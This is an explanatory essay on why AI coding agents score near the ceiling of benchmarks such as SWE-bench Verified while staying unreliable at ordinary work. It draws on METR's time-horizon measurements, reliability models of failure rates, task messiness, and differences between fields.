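# Why AI models can max out coding benchmarks and still be unreliable help at work

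## High coding scores and limited help at work

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks with a fixed method for grading the answers. AI companies use these benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT and Claude, and publish the scores when they release a new model. Most models are now tested as agents, which means they use tools such as a command line and a file editor and take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. In 2026 the best agents solved about 95% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of this kind, but they have been less reliable at helping with ordinary work.

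In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, described an "apparent contradiction" in the evidence at the time. Models outperformed experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost, yet they did not seem "robustly helpful" in automating parts of people's daily work. For example, the best agents could not reliably handle remote executive assistance, which METR classed as relatively low-skill computer work. An executive assistant keeps a manager's calendar, answers routine email, books travel and fills in forms. Few of the individual steps are difficult, and METR thought agents failed more because they struggled to string steps together than because they lacked a particular skill. The best models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could finish some tasks that take an expert hours, but they were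 reliable only on tasks of "up to a few minutes".

METR was discussing benchmarks of every kind, but the gap between scores and usefulness is more puzzling for coding. Exam questions resemble almost nobody's job, so a gap between exam scores and usefulness needs little explaining. SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software, so one would expect a high score on it to carry over to work.

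### One task from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which dates from August 2024, contains 500 past bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. To create it, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection, with three reviewers per problem, and discarded those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

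One of the 500 is labeled django-11099. Django is a toolkit for building websites, and it includes a validator, a small piece of code that checks whether a new username contains only permitted characters. A user reported that the validator accepted a name with a line break at the end. The validator checks names against a pattern that ends in a dollar sign. In Python's pattern language, a dollar sign matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only the very end. The project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes it accepts, fixed the bug by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z` in two validators, one line in each.

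An agent taking the benchmark receives the text of the report and a copy of the project as it stood just before that repair. It does not see the tests used to grade its work. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself and describes its setup in *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent works in a sealed computing environment with no network access, and Epoch has removed the project's later history because it contains the human solution. The agent looks through the files, runs commands and edits the code, one action at a time, until it submits its change.

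An automated grader, a program that runs tests, then checks the agent's work. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. For the username task, such a test would give the validator a name that ends in a line break and check that the name is rejected. Others, called regression tests, pass both before and after a correct repair, so they catch damage to the rest of the project. The agent passes the task only if every test passes, with no partial credit. Because no person reads the code, a clumsy repair that passes scores the same as an elegant one.

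A score of 95% therefore means only that an agent passed the tests for about 475 tasks in this fixed set of 500. For each task, somebody had already noticed the problem, written it up and shown that a solution existed, which is often not the case at work.

An agent's score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. When Epoch upgraded its harness and raised its limits in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher on retesting. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) collects further cases. Researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points by changing the harness. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its model Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model on a test of the same name.

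### Saturation, and the tests that came after

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high on it that it no longer separates them or shows progress. Saturation doesn't show how well those models would do on different tasks.

AI models came close to maxing out SWE-bench Verified in the first half of 2026. In the six months before February, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, as OpenAI noted when it announced that it would stop publishing the figure. OpenAI cited faulty tests and contamination, meaning that problems or solutions from the benchmark had ended up in the models' training data. Scores then rose faster. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April, at 93.9%, Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases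 its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The half-point difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 amounts to two or three tasks. Epoch has estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks are defective, so the benchmark has very little room left to measure improvement.

The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, no longer include any SWE-bench test. Even SWE-bench Pro, the replacement OpenAI had recommended in February, quickly became outdated. By June, Fable 5 had scored 80.3% on it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had replaced it in its rankings with a newer test, DeepSWE.

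DeepSWE is one example of how newer tests are designed differently. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote the benchmark's 113 problems and their tests from scratch instead of taking them from old repairs. The instructions are short, many solutions are acceptable, and a solution takes about five and a half times as much code as one on SWE-bench Pro. One task is to extend a small programming language so that its users can pick out every second or third item of a list. Other tests are closer to workplace conditions. FrontierCode 2.0, which Franzen (2026) singles out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, requires a patch good enough to merge into a real open-source project. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the startup Specific Labs licensed private code from companies and drew only ten tasks from it, though agents attempted them 640 times in all.

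| Test | What the agent has to do | Score | Model and date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve a reported issue in a public Python project | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5, June | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | Solve engineering tasks from public projects | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5, June | R&D World |
| DeepSWE | Build a feature from a brief request | 75.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta), September | Marie |
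| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical jobs at a command line | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Write a patch good enough to merge | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Anthropic |
| Real-SWE | Change a company's private production code | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, September | Specific Labs |

The scores in these rows aren't directly comparable, because both the models and the harnesses differ. GPT-6 Astra also has a successor now, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Marie warns that even a single company's launch table often mixes its own new runs with figures copied from competitors or public leaderboards. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a more consistent comparison, because one outside firm scored the leading coding agents on its own index. Fable 5.1 scored 70 and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.

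Still, the spread in scores is too wide for differences in set-up to explain all of it. In mid-2026, when the best models were passing 19 out of 20 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, no model had fully succeeded on ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild an existing program from scratch. The leading model passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. Scores can also drop when a test gets a new edition. Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, in OpenAI's table, and 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, in Anthropic's. More effort doesn't always help, either. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 at its highest setting cost an average of $44.70 a task on FrontierCode 2.0 and did worse than at the cheaper setting just below.

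AI models have maxed out some coding benchmarks, especially older ones. On several of the tests that have replaced them, the best agents still fail about half the time.

### What counts as help

METR's phrase "robustly helpful" here means consistently saving a person time on ordinary work, without anyone having to redo the output. Consistency matters because a tool that saves an hour one day and wastes an hour the next has saved no time overall, even if some of its work is impressive.

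People often confuse the claim that an AI model helps at work with two others, that it can do a task alone and that it can replace someone in a job. Anthropic's statements about Claude Opus 5.5 show how much the three can differ. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, work that would have taken a team of engineers weeks. The agent did a very large task in this case, though Anthropic picked the example. According to the model's technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of its development work in any sustained way. The company also judged the model to be "far from substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

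All three statements can be true at once. An engineer who gets through a third more work each week has had real help, even though that is far short of double. The pace of AI development also depends on things that no coding agent speeds up, such as the supply of computing power, and a job involves much more than its separable tasks. A benchmark score is direct evidence for only the first statement, and only for tasks like those in the test. The other two need evidence from people at work.

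### What has changed since 2025

METR's "few minutes" described the models of early 2025 and is now out of date. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it advertised the model for filling out online forms, updating customer records, organizing a calendar and drafting summaries in email, which is close to the work of a remote executive assistant, METR's own example. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9%. That is fast progress, but few managers would let a model at that level organize a calendar without checking its work. Agents also still fall short on most of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

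Some tasks given to AI agents now run for days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that the company's engineers had considered infeasible, and a 30-hour run in which the model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Franzen relays an account from an engineer at the software company Vercel, whose team had worked on projects for weeks with other models and then saw them finished and approved within days. Anthropic selected these stories for a product launch. They show that agents can complete very long tasks, which was still a forecast in March 2025, but not how often attempts of that length fail, which a person deciding whether to hand over next week's work would want to know.

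The puzzle has therefore shifted. In 2025 the question was why systems that beat experts on exams could not manage an afternoon of office chores. By late 2026 agents manage many of the chores and some projects that would occupy a team for weeks, and what needs explaining is why the results remain so uneven, from one test to another and between the tests and the workplace. Several explanations are on offer, and more than one may hold:

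- Agents may succeed at some long tasks while being reliable only on short ones, which was METR's own answer.
- The benchmarks may contain faulty tests, or problems whose solutions the models met in training, so that the scores misstate ability.
- Automated graders may accept work that a colleague would send back.
- Agents may lack context, meaning what an experienced worker knows about the project, the people and the priorities that the task description leaves out.
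- Much of a job may consist of organizational judgment, such as deciding what is worth doing and whom to ask, which a benchmark settles before the agent starts.
- Checking an agent's output may cost so much time that even a mostly correct agent saves little.

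## How task length and required reliability could explain the gap

METR bases its explanation on the finding that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Whether a model looks capable or useless then depends on how long the task is and how often the user needs it to succeed. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

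### How METR measures a time horizon

For its March 2025 paper, METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a developer between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours. One of these is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and another is to write a script that converts data between formats (56 minutes). The last seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every task.

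METR then worked out how long each task takes a person. Its own staff timed the shortest ones. For most of the others, it hired professionals with about five years' experience, who worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The human attempts took 2,529 hours in total. METR had no suitable timing for 21 tasks, so it estimated their lengths.

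Agents attempted each task about eight times, and METR reduced every run to a success or a failure. It then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the model's record. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

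The curve uses base-2 logarithms of task length, so every doubling, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20, multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on the original tasks at roughly 0.6, so the odds of failure grow about 1.8 times with each doubling.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread the number as meaning that an agent can work by itself for two hours. The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need much less.

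### From half the time to nearly always

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and about 15 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers are enough to work out the rest of its curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so cutting the task to about a quarter of its length made the odds four times better. For this model, the odds are therefore almost exactly inversely proportional to task length. A 95% success rate requires odds of 19 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 3 minutes, and a 99% rate requires 99 to 1, which it reaches at about 40 seconds.

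The 95% figure is consistent with METR's "few minutes". Even an 80% success rate is low for ordinary work, because an assistant who did twenty 15-minute jobs in a day would get about four wrong.

The figures for 95% and 99% are extrapolations, and METR publishes neither. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short and therefore hard to design and time. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, estimated that each band of task lengths would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. The share of faulty tasks would have to be well under 1%. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to report the model's 99% horizon as zero. An estimated 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are defective, so it could not establish even 95% reliability with any confidence.

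Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately, and Kwa notes that a model's improvement on very long tasks can lower its calculated 80% horizon. At higher success rates, this effect can make a newer model look worse than an older one, as it probably did with GPT-5, from August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, both longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Yet the calculation above gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, shorter than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This is probably because GPT-5's gains on long tasks flattened the curve, not because it was worse at half-minute tasks. The shape of the curve is also open to doubt, since Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty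 barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes the fall in success without explaining it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed about the simplest mechanism that could produce it. He supposed that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human.

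Suppose the agent gets through each minute with probability q. It then gets through t minutes with probability q multiplied by itself t times, or q^t. The 50% horizon h is the length at which q^h equals one half, so the chance of completing a task of length t is:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The agent's chance of success falls with task length by the same rule as radioactive decay, and h is its half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes means a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute of task length. The horizon for a required success rate p, meaning the longest task the agent can complete at that rate, is h × ln(p) / ln(0.5). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes at 80%, 4.4 minutes at 95% and 51 seconds at 99%.

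Those predictions are close to the ones from METR's curve, although Ord's formula has only one adjustable number. The formula also explains something METR's curve doesn't, which is why an agent that can do a day's work can't be relied on to do two days' work. Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

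The half-life also gives a rough estimate of how long agents take to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length. The 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, so closing the gap takes roughly six doublings. At METR's first estimate of seven months per doubling, that is almost four years. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten and adds about two years at that pace. On this account, an agent may sometimes succeed at a task years before anyone can depend on it for the same work.

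Ord noticed that the success rate of the people in METR's data fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than AI models at recovering from earlier mistakes. But the group also included people of differing ability, which would slow the decline even if each person failed at a constant rate.

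### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The chance of success becomes (1/2)^((t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model he tested, with values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones. For people it was about 0.37.

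Ord changed his mind within weeks, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant failure rate. GPT-5's figures also suggest this. With a constant rate, its half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's curve gave 25 minutes.

For the same 50% horizon, a model whose failure rate falls during a task will succeed more often on long tasks, and less often on short ones, than a model whose failure rate is constant. The table compares the curves for a model with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The first falling-rate row uses the value of k that also matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the second uses the value Ord considers typical of agents.

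| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on a 4-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 15 min | 3.2 min | 38 sec | 19% |
| Constant failure rate | 19 min | 4.4 min | 51 sec | 6% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.83 | 15 min | 2.5 min | 21 sec | 11% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 9 min | 46 sec | 3 sec | 20% |

The 99% column runs from 3 to 51 seconds, and we can't tell from the data which figure is most accurate. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven others. Distinguishing between the curves would take more than 10,000 tasks if failures are as rare as one in 10,000. Ord seems right to conclude that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", even though much useful work needs that level of reliability.

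The falling failure rate also doesn't establish that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. METR's curves use data on whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, not on when they failed during a run. Ord pointed out in his first essay that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose half the tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per minute and the other half 0.2%. An agent would succeed on 59% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then predict 35% at two hours, but the mixture gives 44%, because more of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier half. The average failure rate falls even though the rate within each task stays constant.

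### What a 50% success rate consists of

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that tasks do differ this much. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now runs each task six times. If each run were a coin toss, an agent would succeed on all six runs for only one task in 64.

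A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, with some variation from run to run. Trying again helps with the third of tasks that had mixed results, but not with the third that always failed. The agent is already dependable on the remaining third, but the user can't tell in advance from length which tasks those are, so an agent can seem erratic even if it is consistent on every individual task.

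Ord's Monday-and-Tuesday example needs a similar correction. Multiplying the probabilities to get 25% assumes that success on one part is independent of success on the next. If the agent is good at the kind of work that fills both days, its chance of completing both may be much higher.

### Steps, slips and repairs

The same arithmetic is more familiar in terms of steps than minutes. If an agent performs each step correctly with probability p and any mistake makes the whole task fail, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes 100 steps 37% of the time, and raising the accuracy to 99.9% increases that to 90%.

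*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges this formula to find how many steps a model can complete at a required success rate s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p). A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps with 50% reliability, but only five with 95% reliability. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% increases these figures to 693 and 51. A single-step benchmark would show this as a gain of less than one percentage point, even though the model can now complete tasks ten times as long. Small gains near the top of a short-task benchmark may therefore matter a great deal for long tasks, and a model with a near-perfect score can still fail most long tasks.

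The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for illustration, and they tested the first with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named a word each turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

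Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exercise went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to this effect. Errors that lead to more errors would make long tasks even harder than p^n implies. However, Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

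The second assumption is weaker still for modern agents, because they can notice and repair errors. A programmer who introduces a bug, sees a test fail and fixes it loses some time but can still finish the task. METR compared 31 failed runs by an agent using GPT-4 with 32 by one using OpenAI's later model o1. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of the GPT-4 failures but only two of o1's. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. Giving up early is a different problem from accumulating errors, although both cause more failures on long tasks.

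GPT-5's results also count against slips as the main explanation. When asked to add up as many dictionary entries as it could in one go, it managed 2,176 steps while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. By the p^n formula, that is about one error in 10,000 steps. Yet its 80% horizon on METR's tasks was 25 minutes, and few programming tasks of that length involve thousands of separate steps. Choosing what to do next must be much more error-prone than looking up a number and adding it. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their exercise as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

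### Current horizons

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new set, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose to 3 hours 34 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a margin of error from under 3 hours to over 12. Horizons since 2023 had doubled about every 131 days, faster than the original estimate of seven months. At that rate, by the half-life formula, models would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length a little over two years after reaching 50%.

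Models soon outgrew the new set as well. Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She had forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, but concluded within months that this was too low. The tasks were now many times longer than in 2025, but there was still a gap between solving them sometimes and solving them reliably. Of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, and Cotra counts four that it solved reliably.

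METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded task set as "nearly saturated". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, and METR had too few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and horizons continued to grow exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about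 a working week, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

The growth rate is better established than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings are systematically too long or too short. A horizon estimated at one working week could then be anywhere from about two days to more than two weeks.

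### When the horizon is longer than a working day

Suppose a model's 50% horizon is now 40 hours. If its curve is as steep as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was, the model is 80% reliable on tasks of about 10 hours, 95% on tasks of a little over two hours and 99% on tasks of 26 minutes. With a falling failure rate and k at 0.6, those lengths fall to 6 hours, 31 minutes and 2 minutes. Such a model would nearly max out a sound benchmark of well-specified repairs that take an hour or less, and it would still fail half of all week-long projects.

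But most of an executive assistant's jobs take minutes, or an hour or two at most. If length and required reliability were all that mattered, the best agents should by now get at least 19 out of 20 such jobs right. The explanation didn't predict this in 2025. Scores of around 50% on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, are hard to reconcile with that prediction unless the workflows take people far longer than office chores usually do. METR never claimed that its software horizons carry over unchanged to other work, and it expects them to differ greatly between fields.

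Software work inside AI companies seems to fall short of the prediction too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with what OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam had no METR measurements for these models and extrapolated from their scores on a different index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Employees may also ask for things that no one could deliver. Still, a ratio of 30 or 40 is much larger than the factor of 2.3 that errors in METR's timings might explain.

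The reliability a user needs also depends on the work. In his note for METR, Kwa argues that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences and the result is hard to check. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, METR's curve reaches 98% at tasks of about 50 minutes. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably need more help each time.

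Long projects can also go better than the arithmetic suggests if the work is checked along the way. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 20 two-hour pieces, each with a 95% chance of success. If nobody checks until the end, p^n gives a 36% chance that all 20 are right. If a check after each piece catches every failure, and each retry also has a 95% chance of success, the agent needs an average of about 21 attempts across all the pieces to finish the project. This may be why some of the longest successes so far are software migrations and the 30-hour translation of a proof, where tests or a proof checker can catch mistakes early. Office work has few checks of that kind. If an agent books a flight for the wrong week, no test fails, and it may go on to book the hotel for the same wrong dates.

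## Tests of whether task length predicts failure

METR based its explanation on one set of mostly software tasks, in which task length predicts success very well. METR averaged each task's success rate over all the models in its March 2025 paper and found that the logarithm of the time humans take accounted for about 83% of the variation. But length can explain why agents disappoint people at work only if it also predicts failure on other kinds of tasks, and within the range of ordinary jobs.

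Much of that 83% comes from the contrast between decisions that take seconds and longer tasks. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, an essay critical of the measure, refitted the line without the tasks that take under a minute. The slope hardly changed, but length then explained only about 51% of the variation. A METR researcher replied that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers this share, and that length would explain nothing if every task took 47 minutes. That's correct, but few people delegate decisions that take three seconds. For tasks that someone might delegate, about half the variation comes from something other than length. The models seem to share some of that variation, since they still tended to do badly on the same tasks after METR allowed for length, with an average correlation of 0.40.

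### Messy tasks

METR suspected that part of the remainder was due to messiness, its term for features of real work that benchmark tasks mostly lack. It listed 16 of them, such as an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes that the agent can't undo, a limited resource to ration, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each task had, excluding tasks that take only seconds. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

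Agents did worse on messy tasks than length alone would predict, by about 8% for each extra point of messiness. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required the agent to work out a hidden function, with a strong reason to limit how many guesses it tested. The 8% may be an overestimate, because METR picked messiness features that it expected to trouble the models of the time.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reads METR's charts as showing that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been the headline result, since those tasks are the most realistic. But the 30% figure also reflects length, because METR's messier tasks are longer. On messier tasks of under an hour, success had risen by 40 percentage points since the start of 2023, so the best models must have succeeded on at least 40% of those. Success on the tidier short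 tasks rose by the same amount. Messiness therefore lowered success rates without visibly slowing progress, at least on tasks with a messiness score of up to 8.

### Two hours for a newcomer

METR also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on real work from one of its own code repositories. It made six tasks from five recent issues by splitting one in two. METR recorded how long its maintainers needed to complete the tasks, and outside contractors attempted four of them. Maintainers then graded the solutions as they would a colleague's proposed code change, from 0 for a fundamentally wrong approach to 1 for a change they could merge as is.

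| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.88 |
| Second half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min (on a slight variant) | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min (scored only 0.25) | 0 |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They were skilled professionals, but the code was unfamiliar and they often didn't know the tools it used. The agents did about as well as METR's curves predicted from the contractors' times, but much worse than the curves predicted from the maintainers' times, since five-minute jobs should have been easy for them.

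A "two-hour task" on METR's scale takes a newcomer two hours, but at the ratios above, someone who knew the code would need between 7 and 24 minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon would therefore have an even chance of finishing a job that its user could do in 15 minutes. The ratio probably shrinks for longer tasks, since a newcomer has to learn the project only once. It is largest for small fixes to familiar code, which many programmers would also try first with an agent.

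Four tasks are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but METR saw a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours studying the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs from the "under 15 minutes" group.

Even the contractors' times don't explain every result. The first three tasks in the table took contractors between 69 and 93 minutes, and o1 did well on two of them. No model succeeded on the third, writing the comments, in about 30 attempts. METR's impression was that the models, unlike the contractors, knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

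### Horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR applied its method to benchmarks from other fields. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter. He attributes this partly to poor perception. The gap can be even wider for physical work, and he puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

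In 2025, Epoch AI took up a version of METR's puzzle, asking why people still wrote their own email if AI could do hour-long tasks, when most messages take far less than an hour. Epoch thought such differences between fields probably mattered most, though it also pointed to required reliability and to the way real tasks come bundled together. Its example was OSWorld, a test of simple computer jobs. People succeeded on about 73% of them and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best agent scored 42.5%. Agents that could complete hour-long programming tasks half the time were failing at most of these two-minute jobs. Epoch also relayed an example from chess, where a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

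The OSWorld score is now far out of date, and Epoch expected the best agents to pass 85% by the end of 2025. But office work is still not easy for agents, which score around 50% on AutomationBench.

If computer use lags software by as much as METR found, agents could still fail at many ten-minute jobs. Dividing a 40-hour software horizon by 40 to 100 gives a computer-use horizon of between 24 minutes and an hour. If an agent's success rate fell as steeply with task length as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, it would then fail at 14 to 29% of ten-minute jobs, too many for a user to stop checking its work. The ratio may have changed since mid-2025. If it hasn't, and horizons in both fields double every 131 days, computer use is about two years behind software.

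Differences between fields don't rule out length as the explanation, because longer tasks could still be harder within each field. However, in a reply to *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher noted that length was a poor predictor of how difficult tasks were for models on some of the benchmarks in the July study.

### Where longer tasks were barely harder

Kwa's note also mentions a result he can't explain. OpenAI found no correlation between what a client paid for a freelance programming job in its SWE-Lancer benchmark and a model's success on that job. Kwa considers price a decent proxy for the hours an engineer would need, so if METR's account is right, agents should fail more often on the expensive jobs. Price is less precise than timing the work, since a client may pay more because a fix is urgent or because nobody else has taken the job. That could weaken a correlation, but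 it's harder to see why it would remove one.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026), a much larger study, measured task length more directly and found that it mattered surprisingly little. The study drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation, and kept to those on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of the tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 supplied five answers for each example.

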